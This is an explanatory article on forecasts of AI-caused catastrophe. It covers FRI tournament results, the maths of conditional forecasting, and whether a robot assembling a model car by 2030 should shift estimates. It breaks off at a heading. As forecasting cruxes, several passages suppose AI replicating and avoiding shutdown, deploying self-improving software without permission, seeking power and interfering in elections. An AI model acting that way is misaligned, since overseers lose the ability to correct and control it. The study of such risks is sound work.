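# Robotics and other capability milestones as evidence about AI catastrophe

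## Forecasts of AI catastrophe and how evidence changes them

A forecast of AI catastrophe is the probability someone gives to AI causing harm on the scale of a civilization or the whole human species, usually by a stated date. For about a decade, researchers have collected such forecasts from people who build AI systems, people who study the dangers, and generalists with good records of prediction on other subjects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that individual answers run from practically zero to near certainty. Nobody can check these forecasts yet, but it is more tractable to ask which events of the next few years should change them. Advances in robotics are one candidate. A machine that handles objects as deftly as a person might be necessary for an AI catastrophe, a sign of how far AI has advanced, or neither.

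### What counts as a catastrophe

Forecasts of AI catastrophe differ partly because they define "catastrophe" differently. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies how to elicit and score predictions, asked about both catastrophe and extinction in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. As Hadshar explains in a post written with the institute, catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction meant a world population below 5,000. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports a 2023 follow-up that asked about existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. To count as such a collapse, world output would have to stay under $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars), or the population under one million, for at least a million years, starting before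 2100. One participant calculated that an economy of that size would be more than 99% smaller than the present one and would imply the death of roughly 85% of people, so few outcomes that meet the definition of collapse would be mild. From here on, "existential catastrophe" has this meaning unless a source uses another.

People could also lose control of their future without dying. The philosopher Toby Ord counts any destruction of humanity's long-term potential as an existential catastrophe, and he puts the risk of one from AI at 10% by 2120. Hadshar calls his definition strictly broader than the tournament's. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, also uses a broad definition in its question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic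 and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). The 2022 tournament would have counted that outcome only if a tenth of humanity died of it.

The loosest definition of catastrophe in recent use comes from a study that MIT researchers published in June 2026. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the definition covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (which a single bad hurricane can cause), or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the 272 experts on the panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years. It is a mistake to compare that figure with an estimate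 of extinction risk, as people do, because the definition includes much smaller harms.

### How far apart the estimates lie

Fixing the definition leaves plenty of disagreement. In the 2022 tournament 169 people made forecasts between June and October. Some were superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments, and others were specialists in the various risks. These were the median forecasts of AI risk, with about 30 AI experts on one side and 88 superforecasters on the other, as Hadshar gives them:

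| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of humans die, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Both groups' estimates are at least four times as high for mass death as for extinction, so the estimate depends nearly as much on how catastrophe is defined as on who is forecasting.

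The organizers could not pay participants for being right about 2100, so they rewarded them for accurately predicting other forecasters' answers. The five experts who scored best on this measure had a median forecast of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the experts as a whole. Hadshar attributes superforecasters' high scores chiefly to their ability to predict other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so the lower figure may not mean that better judges worry less.

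Months of argument moved neither side much. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as ideal reasoners would, but less puzzling if they were looking for confirmation on questions where they would never be shown to be wrong. They support this by noting that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. The first pattern seems to be weak evidence, because an unbiased person who expects danger only from much stronger AI would also make extreme forecasts only for the long range.

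Surveys of AI researchers produce higher estimates. AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. In the 2023 round, the same question produced a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median doubled while the mean rose only slightly, because a minority with very high estimates had already raised the mean in 2023. About a tenth of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, and AI Impacts thinks that staff of the leading AI companies were underrepresented. The results depend heavily on who answers. When the organizers of the Harvard event asked their audience an adapted version of the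 question, the mean was 50.5%.

Forecasts on the public prediction site Metaculus fall between those of the camps. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 a 5% chance, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points. The widest gap comes from FRI's 2023 study, where the final medians were 0.12% for the skeptics and 20% for the concerned group, a factor of more than 160. FRI picked those 22 people because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't show how far apart two informed people usually are.

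### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast is the probability someone gives to one event if another happens. After the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labor, had arisen by 2070. Superforecasters who answered gave a median probability of 0.225% for AI-caused extinction by 2100 without this supposition, and 1% for extinction with it. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. In a later FRI study of biological risk, the median expert's estimate of the annual risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5% when experts supposed that language models had certain capabilities.

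Such numbers have to obey a rule. Write U for the catastrophe and C for the event that might bear on it, say a robot completing some named task by 2030. Then

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

where P(U|C) is the probability of U given C. The present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates the person would hold after each answer, with each weighted by how likely that answer is. If a "yes" would raise the estimate, a "no" must lower it. A person who expects to be more worried in 2030 whatever happens should be more worried now.

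One skeptic in the 2023 study broke this rule during a call by putting the chance of revising the forecast within seven years at perhaps 50% and adding that any revision would almost certainly be upward. Afterwards, the skeptic realized this meant the forecast was already too low and multiplied it by ten.

The rule constrains low estimates the most. Neither term on the right can be negative, so P(C) × P(U|C) cannot exceed P(U). Someone who gives existential catastrophe a 0.1% chance can therefore give at most a 10% chance to an event that would raise that estimate to 1%, and at most a 0.5% chance to one that would raise it to 20%, the level of the concerned group. The estimate can fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point. If the person thinks a milestone has a 10% chance of occurring and would raise the estimate to 0.5%, then the 90% likely outcome, that it does not occur, would lower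 the estimate to about 0.06%.

A forecaster who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% can still make an enormous update if something sufficiently surprising happens, but cannot coherently expect to make one. A forecaster at 20% has room to move several points up or down, and can coherently think a shift of that size likely in the next few years. So when skeptics report that hardly any foreseeable event would change their minds much, their low starting probability explains a good part of it, whatever their attitude to evidence.

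The rule applies to one person's forecasts at one time, not to a group's medians. A single forecaster who held the superforecasters' 0.225% and 1%, and who meant the same thing by extinction both times, could give AGI by 2070 a probability of 22.5% at most, but the group's median for AGI could be higher. People also break the rule. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to revise incoherent answers, and dropped 13 of 647 sets of forecasts, six because they remained contradictory and seven because they implied a probability of exactly 0% or 100% where that made no sense. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, which draws on work with Rajashree Agrawal, favors keeping such answers. In the post's example, someone starts with 10% for U, thinks through a related event, and finds that the pieces add up to 13%. The mismatch shows that thinking about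 the event taught the person something. Keeping such answers seems right for improving one's own forecast, but it is less helpful for comparing cruxes across people, because sloppy answers could be mistaken for informative ones.

### Cause and sign

Suppose a robot unpacks a flat-pack wardrobe, reads the instructions and assembles it. Someone might raise their estimate of AI risk for either of two reasons. The first is that the milestone may be a cause of risk, or at least an enabling condition. If AI systems could do without people only once machines can mend power lines, then progress toward such machines brings the danger nearer. The second is that the milestone may be a sign of risk, even if the robot makes no difference by itself. It may show that the methods behind it work better than expected, and the same methods are probably advancing in programming and planning too.

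Banning robots would lower the risk of catastrophe if robots are a cause of it, but if they are only a sign of the risk, a ban would leave the risk unchanged and remove one way of measuring it. A sign also loses its value once a better one is available. Someone who already knows from direct tests how capable the leading AI systems are may learn very little from a robotics milestone. If robots are an enabling condition for catastrophe, however, they still matter no matter how much one knows about everything else.

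An event can reduce risk and still be a sign that risk is high. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of AI regulation. Regulation might make AI safer, but its passage in the US by 2030 could mean that AI had developed in ways alarming enough to make the government act. A forecaster might then report a higher risk conditional on regulation while thinking the regulation a good idea. The question put to participants did not specify whether to consider the effect of the event with all else equal or everything the event would reveal about the world in 2030. Based on participants' explanations, the researchers believe that most did the second. Conditional forecasts of this kind therefore show how worried someone would be after a milestone, but cannot by themselves show whether the person thinks the milestone does any harm.

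### Measuring how informative a question is

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the risk, or the gap between two people's estimates. FRI uses the value of information (VOI) to measure the change in one person's estimate and the value of discrimination (VOD) to measure the change in the gap.

VOI starts from the logarithmic score, a standard way of grading forecasts. The forecaster receives the logarithm of the probability given to whatever in fact happened. Someone who said 20% before a catastrophe that then occurs scores −0.70 in base-10 logarithms, and someone who said 28% scores −0.55, which is better because it is closer to zero. Now let q be the estimate before learning the answer to a crux and p the estimate after. If p is the right probability, the expected gain in score from moving to it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q:

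KL(p, q) = p × log₁₀(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₁₀((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is zero when the estimate stays put and grows as it moves. VOI is its average over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C), P(U))

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives existential catastrophe a 20% chance, and gives a 35% chance to AI showing by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If AI shows this, her estimate of catastrophe rises to 28%. If it does not, the averaging rule requires her estimate to fall to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%. The divergence is about 0.0080 for the rise and 0.0027 for the fall. Weighting each by its probability gives 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or 0.0045.

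By itself 0.0045 means little to anybody, so FRI compares it with the most that any question could be worth to Alice. That would be a question whose answer settled for certain whether the catastrophe will occur. For a forecaster at 20% the ceiling is 0.217, and Alice's crux reaches about 2.1% of it. By the standards of the 2023 study this was a good question, similar in value to those the concerned group ranked near the top. (The choice of base 10 affects the raw number only. In bits Alice's VOI would be 0.015, and the percentage would be the same.)

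The ceiling depends heavily on a person's initial forecast. At 25% it is about 0.24, and at 0.1% it is 0.0034, some seventy times lower. A move from 15% to 18% has a divergence of 0.00146, nearly nine times the 0.00017 for a move from 0.1% to 0.2%, even though FRI chose logarithms partly because the second move often seems more significant. The second move is larger only as a share of the forecaster's ceiling, at roughly 4.9% compared with 0.8%. Comparisons of skeptics with concerned forecasters should therefore use these percentages as well as the raw values.

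A question can have a low VOI for two reasons. Either answer may barely change the person's estimate, or one answer would change it a lot but seems so improbable to the person that it adds little to the average. FRI calls events of the second kind red flags when they would raise the estimate. VOI is a forecast of how much a person will learn, so it helps in choosing which events to watch, but once an event has happened, only the estimate conditional on it matters.

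VOD applies the same divergence to two people. If Alice's estimate is a and Bob's is b, their disagreement is

D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

which adds what Bob would gain by adopting Alice's view, if she is right, to what Alice would gain by adopting his, if he is. VOD is the present disagreement minus the disagreement to expect once the answer is in:

VOD = D(now) − [w × D(if C) + (1 − w) × D(if not C)]

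The weight w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C, using the geometric mean of their odds. A positive VOD means the answer should bring the two people closer together, and a negative VOD means it should move them further apart.

In another of FRI's examples, Alice gives AGI a 99% chance of arriving and AI doom a 60% chance, while Bob gives each a 1% chance. They agree that doom would be 60% likely if AGI arrived. If it didn't, Alice would stay at 60% and Bob would drop to 0.4%. Their disagreement is now 1.28. It would vanish if AGI arrived and rise to about 1.53 if it didn't. Their odds for AGI are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, so w is one half and VOD is about 0.52, which makes AGI a strong convergent crux. But neither of them thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. Bob is nearly certain that it will not arrive and that he and Alice will end up slightly further apart than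 they are now. Because VOD is calculated from a mixture of two people's expectations, it can be positive even when one of them may well not expect the disagreement to shrink.

### Embodied AI, robot models and Moravec's paradox

Embodied AI senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a robot arm, a humanoid robot or a self-driving car. Cameras and other sensors measure the surroundings, software selects a movement, and motors carry it out. This cycle repeats many times a second. A chatbot that gives someone instructions for repairing a pump isn't embodied, because it affects the physical world only through that person's actions.

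For decades, most working robots repeated movements that engineers had programmed for one task in one carefully arranged place. A robot foundation model replaces much of that programming with learning. It is a large neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs movements. Developers typically start with a model already trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on recordings of robots at work, many of them made by people steering the robots by remote control. They hope one model will apply what it learns to other tasks, and even to robots of different shapes, as language models apply what they learn from one kind of text to another.

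Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks easy for people are often harder for machines than tasks people find intellectually difficult. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that it was much easier to make a computer play checkers like an adult than see and move around like a one-year-old. He argued that perception and movement feel effortless because evolution refined them over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and perhaps not so hard once a machine can attempt it at all. A newer explanation is that AI has much less data on physical skills, since people have written down an enormous amount of their reasoning but almost nobody has recorded the forces in their fingers while tying a shoelace. If missing data is the problem, robots could catch up quickly once companies gather enough recordings, but if physical skill is intrinsically harder, AI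 could surpass people at most desk work and remain clumsy for a long time afterwards.

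## What forecasters who disagreed said about a robotics milestone

In 2023 Rosenberg and colleagues at FRI asked 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk how their forecasts of AI catastrophe would change if a robot could assemble a detailed model car by 2030. The concerned group would have become somewhat more worried. The median skeptic would not have changed their forecast, even though some skeptics had argued that AI could not destroy humanity without capable robots.

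### How the study worked

The study ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023, just after GPT-4 came out. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree have to describe each other's views fairly and say in advance what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute published the findings in March 2024 in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The peer-reviewed version, Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

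Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. In the 2022 tournament, all 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. FRI found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and expected each to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Two gave lower figures, 9% and 4%.

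The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Skeptics read essays on AI risk and questioned outside experts at three seminars. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarized each other's positions and then looked for cruxes. In a closing survey, both groups summarized the other's best arguments well, so it seems unlikely that they still disagreed because one side hadn't listened to the other.

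Participants and organizers came up with about 250 candidate cruxes. Every two weeks FRI picked about 11 of the most promising and turned them into forecasting questions, 33 in all, with a suggested ten minutes for each. Four more questions got about an hour each. These were whether the US government would adopt a set of AI policies, whether AI would cause two escalating disasters, whether an evaluator would find that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, and whether world output would ever grow by more than 15% in a year. Three of the four were reworked from the ten-minute set. The growth question had a deadline of 2070, and all the others had deadlines around 2030.

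For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and their probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 if it did. FRI used the averaging rule to calculate their probability of catastrophe if it didn't. Not everyone answered every question. The study collected 647 sets of forecasts on 37 questions, an average of about 17.5 people per question.

### The model car

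FRI opened a discussion thread on robotics to look for cruxes, and one robotics question reached the forecasting stage, in the ten-minute set. The question was whether, by January 1, 2030, an AI system would have general robotic capabilities good enough to assemble a circa-2021 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4, a Formula One car, or an equivalent model. The system would have to work autonomously from human-readable instructions, use "appropriate actuators" (the motors, arms and grippers that move things), and produce a satisfactory car. A single demonstration of this, or of something sufficiently similar, would be enough.

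This task is demanding because the robot has to handle small parts precisely and follow written instructions through a long sequence of steps. But the wording sets no limit on time, cost or failed attempts, so a robot that needed a week and a team of engineers on standby could qualify, as long as the engineers didn't intervene. The question also assumes suitable hardware, so it mainly tests software. And although the question is about general capability, a single success would be enough, so it is unclear whether a robot that had trained on this kit and could build nothing else should count.

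The wording comes from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when someone would devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. The question's writers were trying to describe general AI, and nothing in their description concerns danger.

### What the two groups answered

The median concerned participant gave the milestone a 20% chance, and the median skeptic gave it 5%. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe was 25% if the robot succeeded and 20% if it didn't. The skeptics' medians were 0.20% and 0.12%.

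The concerned group's median VOI for the model car question was 0.00089, and the median share of the ceiling was 0.46%. That share is modest compared with the 2.1% for Alice's crux in the earlier example. The question ranked 11th of 37 for the concerned group, though all 37 had already beaten about two hundred other ideas. The skeptics' median VOI was effectively zero. The exact figure, 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, looks like a rounding error from subtracting equal quantities.

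The skeptics' median estimate is two-thirds higher if the robot succeeds (0.20%) than if it fails (0.12%), yet their median VOI is zero. This can happen because each median comes from a separate ranking of the group. In a group of five skeptics, for example, three might hold estimates of 0.02%, 0.20% and 1% whatever the robot does. A fourth might be at 0.05% if the robot fails and 0.10% if it succeeds, and a fifth at 0.12% if it fails and 0.30% if it succeeds. The median estimate would then be 0.12% after failure and 0.20% after success, as in the study, but the median VOI would be zero because three of the five would not change their estimates. The real group was probably similar, with at least half of its members unmoved and a minority who would have updated.

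The concerned group's medians don't fit together as one person's beliefs either. A 20% chance of being at 25% and an 80% chance of being at 20% imply a present estimate of 21%, but the group's median at the start of the study was 25%. The robot question was one of only two on which every concerned participant would have become more worried, so it would be wrong to conclude from the matching 25% medians before and after the milestone that the robot made no difference to this group. The other question was whether an AI would, without being asked, write AI software that was better at writing AI software and then deploy it without permission.

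### Why the milestone would usually narrow the gap

FRI calculated VOD, the expected narrowing of a disagreement, for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The median for the model car question was 0.0069, and only two questions had higher medians. One was about replication and shutdown (0.018), and the other was about whether the computing power needed for the best performance in some major field of AI would drop a hundredfold within a month (0.011).

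The milestone should bring the two groups closer together, even though it does not change the median skeptic's forecast. This would happen mostly if the milestone is missed, which the median forecasts in both groups made much more likely than its being met. If 2030 came without such a robot, the concerned group would lower its estimate of the risk a little, toward the skeptics'.

Some algebra shows when this works. Suppose the skeptic's estimate stays fixed. Let p be the concerned person's probability for the milestone, and let w be the compromise between the two people's probabilities that VOD uses as its weight. Let u₁ and u₀ be the concerned person's estimates of catastrophe after success and after failure. The averaging rule makes the present estimate p × u₁ + (1 − p) × u₀. VOD averages over the same two outcomes with w in place of p. Subtracting the first average from the second gives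 the expected change in the gap, in percentage points:

change in gap = (w − p) × (u₁ − u₀)

(FRI measures the gap on a logarithmic scale, which affects the size of the change but not its direction, unless w and p are very close.)

For anyone who would be worried by the robot, u₁ − u₀ is positive. The gap should therefore shrink whenever w is smaller than p, as it is when the skeptic thinks the robot is less likely than the concerned person does. If two people held the two groups' median forecasts, with probabilities of 20% and 5%, w would be about 10% and the gap should shrink by about half a percentage point. That is 2.8% of their disagreement on FRI's scale, almost the same as the 2.81% that FRI reports for the median pair.

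The concerned person would raise their estimate of catastrophe if robots reached the milestone and lower it if they didn't. Weighted by that person's own probabilities, the two changes cancel out, so the expected narrowing of the disagreement comes entirely from the skeptic's lower probability for the milestone. In effect, the skeptic expects robots to miss the milestone and the concerned person to lower their estimate as a result.

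### Yael and Flint

Rosenberg and colleagues give the robotics forecasts of two participants under the pseudonyms Yael and Flint. Yael's value of information (VOI) was the median for the concerned group, and Flint's was the median for the skeptics.

| | Yael (concerned) | Flint (skeptic) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the milestone | 33% | 75% | |
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 17.5% | 1.1% | 16.4 |
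| Estimate if the robot succeeds | 21.0% | 1.1% | 19.9 |
| Estimate if the robot fails | 15.8% | 1.1% | 14.7 |

Under the formula in the previous section, Yael's divergence is 0.00175 for the rise to 21% and 0.00046 for the fall to 15.8%. Weighting these by Yael's probabilities of success and failure, 0.33 and 0.67, gives a VOI of 0.00089. Yael thought failure twice as likely, but about two-thirds of the VOI comes from the possibility of success because the rise would be larger than the fall. Flint's VOI is zero because Flint's estimate is the same in every row.

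Only Yael's forecast would change, so the gap would widen if the robot succeeded and narrow if it failed. To weight the two outcomes, FRI converts 33% and 75% into odds of 0.49 and 3. Their geometric mean is about 1.22, or a probability of 55%. The expected gap is then a little over 17.5 points, about 1.1 points wider than now. On the logarithmic scale, the disagreement grows by about 10%.

The milestone ranked third for narrowing disagreement, but Yael and Flint should expect to end up further apart. Each is typical of their group in how much they would learn, but they are not a typical pair, because Flint thought the robot 75% likely while the median skeptic said 5%. Flint's estimate was also more than twice Yael's, which makes w larger than p, so the change in the gap is positive. If Flint had said 5% and nothing else had changed, the formula would have given a gap one point narrower.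 Whether the gap widens or narrows depends on which of the two thinks the robot more likely, not on how dangerous Flint thinks robots are.

FRI also identified the question with the highest VOD for each of the 121 pairs, leaving out the growth question because of its later deadline. The question about the robot and the model car ranked third overall but did not have the highest VOD for any pair. The question about replication and shutdown did for 49 pairs, counting its two versions together. A question can have a high median VOD by helping many pairs a little. If it narrows the gap by 3 units for each of three pairs, its median is 3, even if each pair has another question that would narrow the gap by 9. Those other questions may each help only one pair and have medians of zero.

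### What would have moved them more

The table below compares the model car with the questions that mattered most to each group and with a software-only milestone. The estimates of catastrophe are group medians, and "share" is the median VOI as a percentage of the ceiling.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: if yes / if no | Share | Skeptics: if yes / if no | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of risk | 6% / 32.4% | 2.43% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0.00% |
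| Two major powers officially at war for a year | 40% / 18.9% | 2.04% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 0.00% |
| Evaluator finds AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 22.8% | 1.35% | 1.00% / 0.10% | 0.90% |
| Median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 28% / 16.7% | 0.43% | 1.00% / 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters give a 90% chance that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 25% / 25% | 0.00% | 0.75% / 0.19% | 0.45% |
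| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 25% / 16% | 0.48% | 0.12% / 0.12% | 0.00% |
| Robot assembles the model car | 25% / 20% | 0.46% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 0.00% |

Each group would learn most from a change of mind among people it already trusted, the skeptics if superforecasters became worried and the concerned if alignment researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated such a change as a sign of convincing new evidence. The concerned would have given some weight to superforecasters, but the median skeptic would have given none to alignment researchers.

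Otherwise the two groups focused on different questions. The concerned mostly wanted to know whether AI systems would become controllable. They thought there was a 5% chance that the alignment problem would be solved in theory by 2030, and such a solution would have cut their median estimate to 2%. The skeptics' top questions were about lethal technology, AI interfering in an election on its own initiative, and developers having to disable an expensive system after it sought power. Two escalating disasters caused by AI would have raised the median skeptic's estimate to 1.3%, more than ten times its starting level.

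The model car had no comparable effect on either group. For the concerned group, it was about as informative as the coding milestone. The skeptics' median forecast if it succeeded was 0.20%, well below the 1% or more they reported for the most alarming events. But even the best question, the one about replication and shutdown, would remove only about 5% of the median pair's disagreement, or roughly one percentage point. As with the robot, most of that reduction would come from the concerned group lowering its forecasts if the answer was no.

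### Arguments and numbers that don't match

Ash, a skeptic, doubted extinction scenarios that lacked "crazy advancement in robotics". Flint listed, as one of the skeptics' best arguments, that catastrophe would first need AIs "with major physical penetration in our lives", yet Flint's estimate was 1.10% with or without the robot. Quentin, a concerned participant, thought that AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe in many ways that need no robots. Everyone in Quentin's group nevertheless thought the model car would be bad news.

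The concerned group's position is easier to explain. Someone can think robots unnecessary for catastrophe and still take a dexterous robot as a sign that AI is advancing fast. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants reasoned this way. The coding milestone supports this reading, because it involves no physical skill and had nearly the same VOI for the concerned group as the model car. The mathematics milestone fits less well. The concerned group's median estimate was lower if AI solved a famous open problem (20%) than if it didn't (23.75%), even though a solution would also be a striking advance. That may be noise in a small sample, or participants may have seen something worrying in physical skill that they did not see in mathematics.

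The median skeptic thought the robot would not change their forecast, however likely it was. FRI tested this by recomputing the skeptics' VOI using the concerned group's probabilities for each event. The VOI of the question about replication and shutdown rose more than a hundredfold, moving it from eighth place to second, but the VOI of the model car question stayed at zero. If the median skeptic had considered the robot alarming but too unlikely to affect the average, its VOI would have risen too.

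The milestone may have been too weak. Ash's doubts were about how hard it is to keep machines running, and one successful build is no evidence about that. Elsewhere in the study, the wording of a question mattered a great deal. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems tend to seek resources and self-preservation as a means to other goals. A question about whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of this had a median VOI of zero in both groups, while the question about replication, resources and shutdown was among the strongest. A robot that did housework in strangers' homes for a month might likewise have changed the forecasts of skeptics who were unmoved by the model car, but this is a guess, because the study had no such question.

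Meeting the model car milestone by 2030 should barely change the risk estimate of someone who already expects the robots that a catastrophe would require. Someone might believe that catastrophe is impossible without capable robots, give such robots a 90% chance of existing by 2100, and put the risk at 1.1%. If the model car made this person certain that the robots were coming, the estimate would rise only to 1.1% / 0.9, or about 1.2%. For someone who gave capable robots a 10% chance, the same certainty would multiply the risk estimate by ten. Some skeptics did argue that the necessary advances in robotics were unlikely this century, so they should have found the model car alarming if they took it as proof of those advances.

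Flint gave the milestone a 75% chance, and so was closer to the person who expects the robots. That would justify a very small rise after success, but not an unchanged estimate after failure. By the averaging rule, anyone who gives the milestone a 75% chance and would raise their estimate at all after success must lower it three times as far after failure. If Flint really thought physical reach was essential, Flint's estimate should have been somewhat lower if robots still couldn't build a toy car in 2030. Expecting success also can't explain the skeptics' answers in general, because their median probability for the milestone was 5%.

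Haste is a better explanation. Participants had ten minutes to judge both the chance of the milestone and its effect on a forecast for the rest of the century, and the easiest choice was to leave the forecast unchanged. In notes to the study's data, the Forecasting Research Institute describes Eve, a skeptic who gave a question about harmful AI-assisted cyberattacks a 15% chance and kept the same 3% estimate of catastrophe either way. When FRI put nearly the same question twice, extra time changed the answers. The skeptics' median estimate, if an evaluator found AI capable of replicating and evading shutdown, was 0.25% in the ten-minute version and 1% in the one-hour version. The concerned group's estimate in the event of two escalating AI disasters fell from 37% to 17% with the longer time. If participants had spent an hour on the model car question, the result might well have been different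 from zero.

Skeptics' responses to other milestones probably matter at least as much. The median skeptic was equally unmoved by AI that writes long programs without bugs, predicts events better than superforecasters, solves famous problems in mathematics or publishes review articles in good journals. Skeptics reacted when AI did harm or sought power, but hardly at all when it only became more capable. People who reason this way would be expected to give the model car a zero whether or not they think robots are necessary, so the zero is weak evidence that they consider robots unimportant.

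Many skeptics also thought that a catastrophe would require a long series of things to go wrong. On that view, a dexterous robot might matter much more in combination with another development than by itself. FRI asked about one event at a time, so the study cannot show how skeptics would react to learning that AI could both assemble machinery and avoid being shut down.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

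With 11 people on each side, a few different recruits could have changed the rankings. To see how much, FRI repeatedly drew 11 people at random from the real participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculated the VOI rankings each time. For the concerned group, the questions about rapid economic growth and alignment researchers changing their minds nearly always ranked near the top. Most other questions were hard to rank against each other, and much of the skeptics' ranking was noise. The model car question's 11th place in the concerned group is best read as somewhere in the middle.

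The ranking for narrowing disagreement is less sturdy than 121 pairs might make it seem, because each participant belongs to 11 of them. If a single skeptic changed a 5% forecast for the robot to 75%, as high as Flint's, up to 11 pairs could switch from narrowing to widening. Many of the questions ranked below the model car also had only slightly lower medians.

FRI drew one side mostly from the small community of competitive forecasters and the other mostly from people close to AI safety research, so their medians don't represent how the public, or AI researchers in general, would interpret such a robot.

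Participants may also have misjudged how they would change their own estimates. When FRI asked about particular AI policies, concerned participants often expected their estimates to change very little if governments adopted those policies. During those same two months, three of them lowered their estimates, one from 60% to 30%, because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. Participants' answers about the model car were also predictions of their own reactions, and there is little evidence about how well people make such predictions.

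## The view that catastrophe requires capable robots

Some skeptics in the FRI study thought that AI could not destroy humanity without capable robots, and several writers outside the study have made similar arguments. Put together, the case goes roughly like this:

1. AI runs on chips, electricity and spare parts, and people make, deliver and repair all of them.
2. An AI that removed people before machines could do this work would soon stop running, so an AI that plans to survive has a strong reason to keep people alive.
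3. Killing everyone takes enormous physical reach, because people live almost everywhere.
4. Machines acquire physical skills more slowly than intellectual ones.
5. Even after someone invents a machine that can do a job, the machine takes decades to spread.

If this view is right, AI could remain unable to cause an existential catastrophe for a long time after surpassing people at nearly every intellectual task. The argument combines two problems that an AI would face, keeping itself running and killing people. A machine suited to one may be useless for the other.

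### Why AI depends on people

The journalist Timothy B. Lee argued in Vox in 2014 that machines depend on people for energy, raw materials and repair, and probably will continue to. According to Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014), he accepted that robots might one day look after other machines, but he saw an infinite regress, because robots able to build, fix and supply every machine in the world would be so complex that they would need still more robots to service them. Evolution solved this problem with the cell, a fairly simple building block that copies itself, and Lee thought robots were unlikely to have anything similar soon.

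The regress is the weakest part of the argument. Two robots of the same model could repair each other, and a factory can make parts for its own machines. Lee only needs to claim that robots would have to take over every job that people now do to keep AI running, and that there are a great many such jobs. In a 2023 article in his newsletter, Understanding AI, he wrote that few if any robots could fix overhead power lines or underground fiber-optic cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. How far robots have come since then is disputed, but the list shows how ordinary much of the work is.

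Rosenberg and colleagues report that some skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) study expected a "long tail" of tasks that would require people even after AI could do most cognitive work. These jobs depend on one another. Suppose that keeping AI running takes 1,000 kinds of physical job, from mining copper to replacing the pumps that cool a data center. If machines can do 990 of them, AI still depends on people for the other ten, and if nobody does those ten, the rest will eventually stop too. A reader commenting on FRI's summary of the study wrote that nobody has ever automated supply chains fully enough for them to become self-sufficient. Forecasters who rely on precedent therefore have no cases to start from.

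### Why killing everyone is hard

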